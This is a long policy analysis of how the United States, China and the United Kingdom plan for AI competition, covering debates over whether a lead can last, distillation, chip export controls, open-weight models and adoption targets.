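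In the security part, officials wrote that the risks in American frontier models were likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries would have "in the near future". They were therefore planning their defences around a short lead but their diplomacy around a lasting one. These plans are consistent only if the alliance forms quickly, before Chinese models are as good as American ones.

### The argument that no lead lasts

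In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson published the most direct attack on the plan's central assumption, that the race can be won. The plan compares the AI race to the space race, which ended when Americans landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI has no such end point, because both sides keep accumulating capabilities. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They write that if officials mean one of these, they should defend it openly.

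Their stronger argument is that knowledge is leaky. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models openly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built some of its own models on them. Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

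Distillation is harder for the leader to prevent than publication, since a company has to show customers its model's outputs to sell it. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced jokes from GPT-4. This suggests distillation, although V3 could have picked up some of ChatGPT's writing from the internet. The American company Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in deliberate distillation campaigns it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

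The example that matters most to Arbel and Tokson is OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, and the example involved no copying of outputs, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully.

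In general, a laboratory that explores ten ideas to find the one that works has to test all ten, while a rival that learns which one worked can skip the other nine. Arbel and Tokson conclude that moving faster can also speed up a competitor. They add that o1 hurt the American lead in another way. Much of that lead had rested on chips, data and capital, and o1's breakthrough shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate as well as follow.

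The four months between the first public version of o1 and the release of R1 are only one data point. They also somewhat understate how far behind DeepSeek was, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, before R1 came out. DeepSeek did not build R1 from nothing in that time, since it was already a capable laboratory with related work under way. The case shows that a rival can match a known result quickly, but not whether it can keep doing so when the next result needs ten times the compute.

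Arbel and Tokson would protect the American lead through chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation, and they would like American AI to be the most reliable as well as the most capable. But they object to treating the lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that drugs, cars and power plants go through. They fear that believing in a race will cause one, as each country sees the other's investment as hostile, and that developers will give AI systems too much authority because human oversight is slow. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accepted some risk in exchange for speed, telling the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the agreement between an AI system's goals and those of the people it serves.

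### The case for a lasting lead

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson themselves name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. They explain that these leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than ideas. But frontier AI also depends on factories, because it runs on advanced chips. A laboratory can learn from a paper which method works and still lack the chips to apply it at full scale.

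This reasoning underlies the plan's export controls. According to the plan, America and its close allies have near-monopolies on many components and steps in chipmaking. It proposes extending the controls from whole chipmaking systems to the parts inside them, and using location features on advanced chips to check that none have reached countries of concern. A country also needs compute after it has built a model, to serve hundreds of millions of users, run AI in its armed forces and operate large numbers of AI research agents. China could therefore match the best American model and still be able to run far fewer copies of its own model.

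Electricity is the American weak point. The plan says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that the path to dominance depends on changing this. Much of the plan's infrastructure section follows from that belief, including faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres and power plants, and training for electricians. Arbel and Tokson also cite electricity as a reason to doubt that the American lead will last, but they overstate the gap when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. China added roughly 430 gigawatts, which is an enormous amount for one year but about a third of the American total.

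The most ambitious argument is that a lead would compound once AI did most AI research. Arbel and Tokson reply that diminishing returns are normal in technology. In language models, each further gain of the same size has tended to require a multiple of the compute used for the last. Self-improving AI would then run into limits on hardware and power, and a competitor whose systems reached the same stage a little later would catch up. The disagreement is over whether each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. This is unsettled, though automated research is much less speculative in late 2026 than when officials wrote the plan.

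Both sides tend to measure the lead in months, but the same lag in months can mean very different gaps in capability. If the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. To use invented numbers, a six-month lag makes the leader's systems 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and four times as capable if AI research speeds up and capability doubles every three months. The follower can therefore copy every advance on schedule and still be in more danger than before. If progress later slows, the factor shrinks again, so the lead might be both decisive and temporary. Its value would depend on what the leader did in the meantime, which raises Arbel and Tokson's question about conquest again, because a leader who does nothing drastic will eventually face an equal.

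There is also a defensive case for racing, which does not depend on gaining a lasting lead. Vice President Vance has worried that an American pause could leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Even if being first does not bring permanent power, being second could be dangerous, because the country behind has to defend itself against attacks it cannot yet reproduce. This justifies staying close to the frontier and defending against whatever appears there. It is a weaker argument for refusing a safety test that takes a few weeks, unless the rival is only a few weeks behind.

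The Action Plan depends on a lasting lead, so it ought to guard against leaks, but it does little to prevent them. Its only recommended action for protecting companies' innovations from spies and insiders is for agencies to collaborate with leading developers. The technical standards it proposes for highly secure data centres are for military and intelligence use. Arbel and Tokson judge that American AI companies are often unable to keep out skilled state hackers, and that a real race would involve espionage. The plan also has no measure aimed at distillation, although its drafters wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Part of the difficulty is that the export programme conflicts with secrecy, because rivals can also query and imitate an American model that runs in every allied ministry.

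### How large is the gap?

The plan includes assessments that would test its main assumption. CAISI was to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to compare how far each country's security services had adopted AI. The gaps between the two countries can change independently. China could trail in models and lead in adoption, or match American models while having much less compute to run them.

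In late 2026 it is fairly clear that the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. That lag, two years after o1, gives each side's case a little support. Chinese laboratories have followed closely despite chip controls and huge American investment, but copying has not let them pass the leaders.

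The gap between the best American and the best Chinese AI may be larger than leaderboards show, however, because the leading companies have stronger systems that they have not released. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a distilled model, which may do well on the kind of question it has imitated and worse on unfamiliar work. But many buyers care about price, speed and reliability, and pressure to economise on chips has pushed Chinese laboratories to keep costs low. A cheap model that is six months behind may therefore be a more serious competitor to the export programme than its score suggests.

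### From the Action Plan to "super intelligence"

The administration has not published a replacement for the Action Plan, but it has changed some of the ideas around it. The order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) contains a section on the secure deployment of frontier models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the government would have 30 days to review a system. The president had just shelved an earlier draft to protect the US lead over China, but he accepted this review, in which companies take part voluntarily.

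In August, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) described the competition more cautiously. The document, which Congress requires, covers submarines, missiles and biotechnology as well as AI. It warned that "approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It listed AI among the technologies whose consequences and timing remain uncertain, and gave a different reason for leading in them, which is that leadership reduces the risk that a breakthrough catches the country by surprise. This reason does not depend on winning a permanent prize, and it would hold even if the American lead shrank to a few weeks.

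The strategy has a part on resilience, which it describes partly as a form of hedging. Its model is the nuclear triad of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, because no single breakthrough can defeat all three. It also advises against competing where capable adversaries "can readily counter U.S. moves with less effort". It does not apply this advice to AI models, but the advice fits Arbel and Tokson's account of distillation well. If a rival can reproduce an expensive model cheaply, spending more on the next model may be the kind of contest the strategy warns against. Chips and factories, which a rival can't easily copy, would be a better use of the money.

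The strategy also allows for "cooperative mutual restraint" where that serves American interests, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on placing weapons of mass destruction in space. It does not propose a limit on AI, but it calls for regular assessments of where the country should compete, deny others an advantage or exercise restraint, and AI is one of the technologies those assessments would cover. The Action Plan had no category for restraint.

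The order Trump signed on 29 September was more public and changed less. It told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Trump disliked the word "artificial" because he thought it made the technology sound fake. The new term means whatever the law already defines as AI, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The term now covers even spam filters, so its use in American documents does not imply a forecast of machines that surpass people in every field.

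On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to accept independent audits and to have a board committee review reports on their controls. The announcement contained no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The agreement followed a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, over which OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit, and calls from several of the companies' own leaders for a slower pace. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of a slower pace, spoke afterwards of winning, and winning safely.

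The accord could still matter if, as Kupor and other officials believe, audits and direct reports to boards bring securities law into play, presumably because a company that misleads its investors about risk can be liable. Liability is a real incentive for Anthropic and other large developers, which have a great deal to lose. But securities law protects shareholders, whose interests differ from those of people outside the company whom a model might harm.

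Trump announced the new task force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it, that it answers to the president and his chief of staff, and that its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its members disagree about how to do this. Curi describes one camp around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who have quietly encouraged some oversight, and another that includes David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who worry that new rules would slow development. Kupor said there was no disagreement about the goal of winning.

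The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of risk in three areas, one of which is "model control and accountability". The 2025 plan described control of AI as a research problem that stood in the way of military use. Officials now list it as a risk to the country, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is a considerable change in fifteen months, although the study is not binding.

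### Open-weight models

American policy on open-weight models is a good indication of whether officials think the race with China is for the most capable AI or for worldwide use of American technology. Releasing a frontier model's weights gives China the model for free, which reduces any American lead in capability, but it is also a cheap way to spread American technology.

In 2025 the second view prevailed. The Action Plan praises open models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also calls them geostrategically valuable because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and it says America should have "leading open models founded on American values". The actions it proposes are modest, such as better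 access to compute for researchers and help for small businesses that adopt open models. It lets each developer decide whether to release its weights.

The best open models are now Chinese, so the plan has failed to meet its own goal of American leadership in open models. This failure matters most for the claim about standards, because a foreign company or university that wants the strongest model it can run and modify itself will often choose a Chinese one.

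The August 2026 strategy does not mention open-weight models, though its list of critical technologies includes foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots), interpretability and control, AI security and several other subfields. The omission is weak evidence of a change of mind, because the strategy is about national security and leaves much commercial policy to others. Still, officials had called open models geostrategically valuable a year earlier, and they or their successors left these models out of a strategy about that kind of value.

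The government's pre-release reviews of frontier models have exempted open-weight models, but the administration is considering extending the reviews to them. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. A check before release matters more for open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model if it finds a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument for the exemption is that reviews would burden the small American developers who are already behind, while Chinese developers kept releasing models without review. Extending the reviews would bring American policy closer to treating capability as the prize in the race.

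### If the lead closes, progress is very fast, or the two sides agree

If Chinese models became as good as American ones and stayed there, the adoption programmes would keep all of their value. So would the power plants and data centres, because a country needs them to use AI, whoever invented it. Cyber defence would become more urgent, as would the plan's screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from making pathogens. American AI exports would have to compete on price, reliability and service. Chip controls would lose part of their justification, though they could still limit how much AI China can run.

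The case for light regulation depends on why the US lead closed. If it closed because knowledge leaks, moving faster gains the United States little, and a month of testing sets it back only about a month. But an official who still believes the winner will gain a lasting advantage would draw the opposite conclusion, since a closer race makes every delay more dangerous. Evidence that China has caught up would therefore not persuade Washington to slow down without evidence that the winner's advantage would be temporary.

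Very fast progress would do more damage to the plan. Companies would not have time to retrain workers, and new power plants would open after the period when they were most needed. The case for leaving regulation until later would also fail, because there might not be time to regulate later. A 30-day review would take up a quarter of a four-month lead, but it would mainly delay release, since a laboratory can go on training its next model during the review. The government would also be tempted to keep the best models at home, as it did for a few weeks in June 2026, and each time it did so it would weaken the alliance that the export programme was supposed to build. Research on interpretability and control, model testing, and intelligence on foreign projects were hedges in 2025, but they would need to become the centre of the strategy.

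An agreement to limit AI would end the pursuit of dominance, but much of the plan would still be useful. The United States would need to know where advanced chips are, what foreign laboratories are building and how capable a given model is. The Action Plan calls for tools to find out all three, and officials could verify a treaty with the same location checks they designed to enforce export controls. The section on diplomacy would need the most rewriting, since its only approach to China in international bodies is to counter Chinese influence.

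The August strategy contains the beginnings of a policy for that case. It calls for the country to stay ready to compete in case an adversary abandons an agreed restraint, and its precedents show why. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. A dialogue between Washington and Beijing on AI would face a similar problem, because a laboratory can train a model in an ordinary data centre. But the United States did not regret giving up its own biological weapons, which it had judged to be of little military use. It would gain for the same reason from a limit on AI systems that neither side could control.

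## China: spreading AI through the economy

The American plan treats China as a competitor for the same prize, but the Chinese government's most specific AI targets measure how widely AI is used in China. In August 2025 the State Council issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which called for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 China would have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy". The council's 2017 goal, for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, depended on how China compared with other countries, whereas China could meet the new targets whatever other countries did.

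### What AI Plus takes for granted

The policy, usually known as AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants AI used in seed breeding, childcare, disaster warning, the tendering of public contracts and companionship for old people. It also wants test sites where industries can try out applications, rules that tolerate failed trials, and university course credit for open-source work. Computing power should be cheap, easy to use and available to everyone, according to the policy.

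The comparison with electricity explains most of these choices. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rearranged their buildings and work around them, which took decades. If AI is similar, most of its value comes from use, being some months behind the best models matters little, and workers have time to retrain. The council does not argue for these beliefs, but its ten-year schedule and its proposal to handle job losses through skills training, re-employment and assessments of employment risk make most sense if progress is gradual.

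There is a good historical case for this picture. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that the countries that rose in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, and not always those that pioneered it. But he also finds that China has been weaker at spreading innovations than at producing them, which is a warning for Beijing.

The headline targets would not reveal that weakness. The council's list of smart devices includes phones, cars, wearables and household appliances, so the penetration rate could rise simply because people replaced their old phones. A later policy document, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), is more demanding. Its goals include the deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing and the selection of 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Even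 these goals measure adoption rather than its benefits. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Arcesati sees a lot of hype in the policy and warns that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

### One line on general AI

In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The plan's list of technologies to encourage includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the plan was the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. An online forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, objects that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the drafters probably don't understand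 what it means.

The line has other possible explanations. The Chinese word for "general" in it, *tongyong*, is also the ordinary word for "general-purpose", so the drafters may have meant something less dramatic than the AGI of American debates. They also wrote of exploring "paths", and the State Council had asked for "multi-path technology exploration" the year before. Many American companies are betting that training larger models with more compute is the path to AGI. Officials who doubt that scale alone is enough, and who are short of chips anyway, would sensibly fund several approaches and commit to none. On this reading, the line is a hedge, and the plan would lose almost nothing if AGI never came.

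Readers disagree about the tone of the rest of the document. Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing is playing it safe with AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI, although Chinese developers had built seven of the world's 28 highest-scoring language models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the drafters promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The two readings are compatible if leadership means being ahead in using AI and in making the equipment it needs. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the drafters prioritized broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

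### Is China racing?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI. Chan said they want a general-purpose technology that improves many sectors, and that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines such as cars and robots. Spending supports this view. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

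China's AI effort is also scattered. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed with Chinese regulators by November 2025, and found uncoordinated competition with no sign of a state-backed sprint to AGI. A government in a sprint would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, but the State Council asked for a national network that serves everyone. The registry covers only models offered to the public, however, so a secret state project would not appear in it.

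Those who think China is racing point to what its companies say and to the state's chip policy. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and so does Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Chan also compares the state's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. The *China Bulletin* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes pressure from Beijing on AI labs to use domestic hardware.

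Neither China's low spending nor its chip drive settles whether it wants AGI. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to official priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital, and a country that wanted AGI but couldn't buy the chips would also spend little. A government that only wanted robots, phones and a modern army would still want its own chips after Washington had cut off the best foreign ones. An essay in American Affairs suggests that China may focus on diffusion because it sincerely believes in that approach, not because it is settling for less than the frontier. Beijing's use of a large new supply of chips would be better evidence, but it has not yet had one.

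Chinese companies' work on AGI matters even though China's state plans do not set AGI as a goal. The American action plan does not set that goal either, yet American companies pursue AGI with the government's encouragement. China could therefore end up close to AGI without a state plan to get there. An American planner worried about what Chinese systems will be able to do has to watch DeepSeek as well as the State Council. But the published plans contain little evidence that Beijing is secretly directing a sprint to AGI.

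Official aims had not visibly moved towards AGI by the autumn of 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reported in late September that officials were still focused on wide domestic use that they could monitor and steer. The state newspaper China Daily (2026), in *AI focus shifts to application and regulation*, described a move away from developing the technology for its own sake. Two months before VandeHei's report, President Xi had spoken in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took this as a sign that Beijing was raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of its geopolitical strategy, though that would not make AGI the goal.

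### What open-weight models do for the strategy

Most leading American companies sell access to closed models, while Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their best models. Chan reports that on the platform Hugging Face, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads, and developers have built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family has overtaken Meta's Llama, and the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts Qwen at more than 700 million downloads and over 180,000 derivative models.

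These numbers overstate actual use somewhat, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and many of the files are small models that people try once. Developers also earn nothing directly from downloads, and Chan notes that American companies make far more money from their models. But businesses do use the Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, has said that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he described as fast and cheap.

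Open weights suit China, which wants AI used throughout its economy but has too few chips. A factory can adapt a free model and run it on its own machines, and laboratories can adopt each other's methods, as Z.ai did with a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computing and memory needed to process long texts. When a foreign company downloads Qwen and runs it on its own chips, Alibaba gains a user abroad without using any of its own compute, which an American company serving a closed model cannot do.

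*Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese strategy that combines open development with rapid deployment across industry. Deployment produces data about how real factories work, which can improve the next generation of industrial AI. According to *China's use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026), a summary of the commission's work, the commission warns that American controls restrict the chips for training frontier models but are badly suited to stopping industrial AI from improving in this way. The argument is plausible for machines such as robots and inspection cameras. It is less convincing for the general reasoning ability of language models, since data from a textile mill probably doesn't help a model write better software.

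State support has been important to all this, but the companies had their own commercial reasons to publish. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, December 2025) concludes that government backing was a substantial cause of success but not the only one, and warns that nothing guarantees this support will continue.

### Guarding the best models

Signs of restraint appeared within four months. By early April 2026, several laboratories, including MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba, had announced new models without releasing the weights. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) found their explanations strikingly similar and suggested official pressure as one possible reason. This is weak evidence, because companies often delay releasing weights so they can sell access first.

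In closed meetings that began in June, the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released. On 16 October the ministry published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026), which proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. They concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Exporters had to start registering covered transfers that day, and the public could comment until 15 November.

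The proposal is much narrower than a ban on open models. In answers to journalists, the ministry explained that technology companies had already published would fall outside the controls, and that new open-source releases would get a licence more or less automatically (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though companies using their own overseas cloud could also get an automatic licence. The ministry proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

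The ministry's explanation gave keeping AI under human control as one of its purposes, a concern that has little to do with market share. The ministry also promised to take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced, which makes sense only if officials think the newest systems are worth withholding and older ones are not. In AI Plus, the council wanted AI to be "open-source and accessible", which is consistent with the list only while the models China gives away are no longer its most sensitive ones.

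For now, Chinese companies are still releasing open models. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available for download while the ministry was consulting. On 22 October, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies could continue selling "as usual". In her Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is allowing releases while making clear that it can stop them. That seems right, because companies now need to report before they publish certain models, so officials could delay a release without passing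 a new law.

### Sharing AI abroad

In AI Plus, the council proposed to treat AI as "an international public good" and to help countries in the Global South build their own capacity. A month earlier, at the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Fudan University. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for open-source exchange, shared infrastructure and support for developing countries. These aims suit a technology that gains value as it spreads, and a government that expected one country to win the AI race permanently would have little reason to propose them.

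Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes most of them as Asian, African or Latin American, and says the organisation had not yet settled its leadership. Members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organisation is not part of the United Nations, although in AI Plus the council had called the UN the main channel for governing AI.

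The October proposal gives membership some practical value because the ministry promised easier terms for exports of technology that members need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. If Beijing later tightened its controls on the best open models, members might still receive models that other countries could not get. AI would then shift from a public good toward a benefit for friendly governments, which is close to what Washington wants from its own alliance.

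### If the best models pull far ahead and chips stay scarce

Chinese planners must meet fast-growing demand for chips with factories that cannot buy the best equipment. Domestic chips made up 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. But the domestic share also rises when foreign chips stop arriving, so a higher share can coincide with a shortage. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips.

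Chan identifies advanced chip production as the main bottleneck. Chinese factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so they print each layer in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and makes the rest expensive. The factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

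The adoption targets make this problem worse. A company trains a model once, but an agent needs chips for as long as it works. Suppose a country has two units of AI chips, one for training models and one for serving users. Over several years the share of people using agents doubles, each user gives them 20 times as much work, and better engineering cuts the compute needed for each task to a fifth. Serving users then takes eight units. If the country's total has grown fivefold, to ten units, only two are left for training. With the same growth in chips and slower adoption, it could have had four or more. The numbers are invented, but adoption does compete with training for chips. In AI Plus the council asked for both affordable compute for all and breakthroughs in very large clusters, without ranking them.

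Much of AI Plus would still work if Chinese models fell far behind. A delivery drone or a camera that finds flaws in steel does not need the world's best language model. Chinese work on making models cheaper to train and run would become more valuable. But software, finance and scientific research, which the council also wants AI to transform, would suffer if Chinese firms used systems far weaker than their competitors'. Chan reports that American companies now share information to block distillation, so copying their models would help less than before.

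If Chinese models fell further behind, officials would probably feel the gap first in security. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Beijing's worry about what Anthropic's Mythos model implies for cyberattacks, and Chinese companies' efforts to develop their own versions. A government can accept second-best AI in its factories for years, but not easily in the defence of its power grid. AI Plus therefore assumes that good-enough models will stay within reach. The chip programme is the main hedge against that assumption failing, but the gap may open before the programme delivers.

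### If other countries bar Chinese models

A foreign ban on Chinese models would have little effect on China's domestic targets. But Chinese companies would find it harder to earn money abroad, and the ban would weaken China's claim to set standards and its offer to developing countries. The damage would depend on which countries joined the ban. The United States had not decided by August 2026, when Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source who called limits on the use of Chinese models an "access and procurement fight" still under negotiation.

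Open weights are hard to ban. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how developers lose control of models they release this way, and a foreign government could not find every copy either. It could still forbid its own agencies and contractors to use Chinese models, which would be enough to deter many large firms. Online services are easier to block, and they also send users' data to the supplier. The October proposal would oversee local installations but not online services, so Beijing's own rules favour the form of access that foreign governments could most easily cut off. If Chinese officials expected widespread bans, they would do better to encourage open releases.

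A ban that extended to devices would do more damage. China's plan puts AI into cars, phones, robots and household goods, many of which Chinese firms want to export. The Sinica debate touched on a recent American move to bar most foreign-made routers. Governments that fear Chinese chatbots may have similar reasons to fear Chinese cars that record sound and video and update their own software. The industrial side of AI Plus would still raise productivity in China, but Chinese firms would have fewer foreign buyers for their products.

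### If AI begins to speed up AI research

This failure would do the most harm to the plan. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts AI systems that improve their own successors at the center of the American debate over chip controls on China. With too few chips, China could run fewer AI research agents, so the shortage would slow its research as well as its training, just as the leader sped up. The plan has stages in 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the conditions it assumes might no longer hold before 2030.

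The council would have to concentrate compute that it had promised to everyone and turn the half-sentence on paths to general AI into a programme. Officials would also want to stop companies from publishing methods that a faster rival could use. Beijing can already use the October controls to hold models back, and in September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. The controls and the agreement are useful hedges, but neither gives China more compute.

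Industrial adoption would keep more of its value than one might expect. An AI that designs a better battery still needs someone to build the factory, and robots, sensors and experienced suppliers would become more valuable if AI made good ideas plentiful. China is strong in all of these. They would protect it less against a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, who could dictate terms even to the country with the best factories. If Beijing came to fear that outcome, outsiders would probably first notice a change in where chips were sent. Moving compute from the national network to one or two laboratories, together with a long halt in open releases, would show that officials no longer believed AI was like electricity.

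## The United Kingdom: relying on American models

Britain, like China, wants AI throughout its economy, but it depends on American companies for most of the best models. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 with the help of the technology investor Matt Clifford. City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) cites Starmer's promise to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy.

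A year later the government counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as complete, according to a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The government had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and power, and had committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The UK government's infographic version, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), gives the capacity as 21 exaflops in 2025 and the target as 420. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

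The rest of the plan is mostly about using AI. AI software helps read a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, and 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities have an AI note-taker for meetings. Ministers want AI tutors that could help up to 450,000 poorer pupils, AI training for 10 million workers by 2030, and the fastest AI adoption in the G7. They also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in British companies.

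Ministers were unusually open about the plan's assumptions. When an MP asked in January 2026 about the merits of a British frontier laboratory, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that American companies provided most frontier capabilities. He said the government's approach was "to ensure the UK can access the best global models" while safeguarding national interests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The sovereignty programme also had American partners. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an earlier ministerial answer that presented the Sovereign AI Unit's work with Anthropic as part of making Britain "an AI maker, not just a taker".

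Britain has a strong economic case for buying access to American models. It has assigned £1.6 billion to sovereign AI, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend roughly 300 times as much in 2026 alone. A British laboratory with £1.6 billion would give hospitals and firms a worse model than they could rent. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, drew the same conclusion about data centres. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* quotes her saying that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China".

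### Which measures need the best models

Many of the plan's measures need only a competent model rather than the newest one. The X-ray tools are specialised image-reading programs. A leading language model from a year ago, or a good open-weight model, can summarise a council meeting. Officials developed Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, with Google's Gemini, but they could switch it to another model after some rewriting and testing.

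Cyber defence is different, because defenders have to find the flaws in their systems before an attacker with the newest model does. Businesses also need models close to the frontier. A British software company whose tools improve every year will still lose customers if its American competitors have much better ones. The AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, needs American developers to give it access to them.

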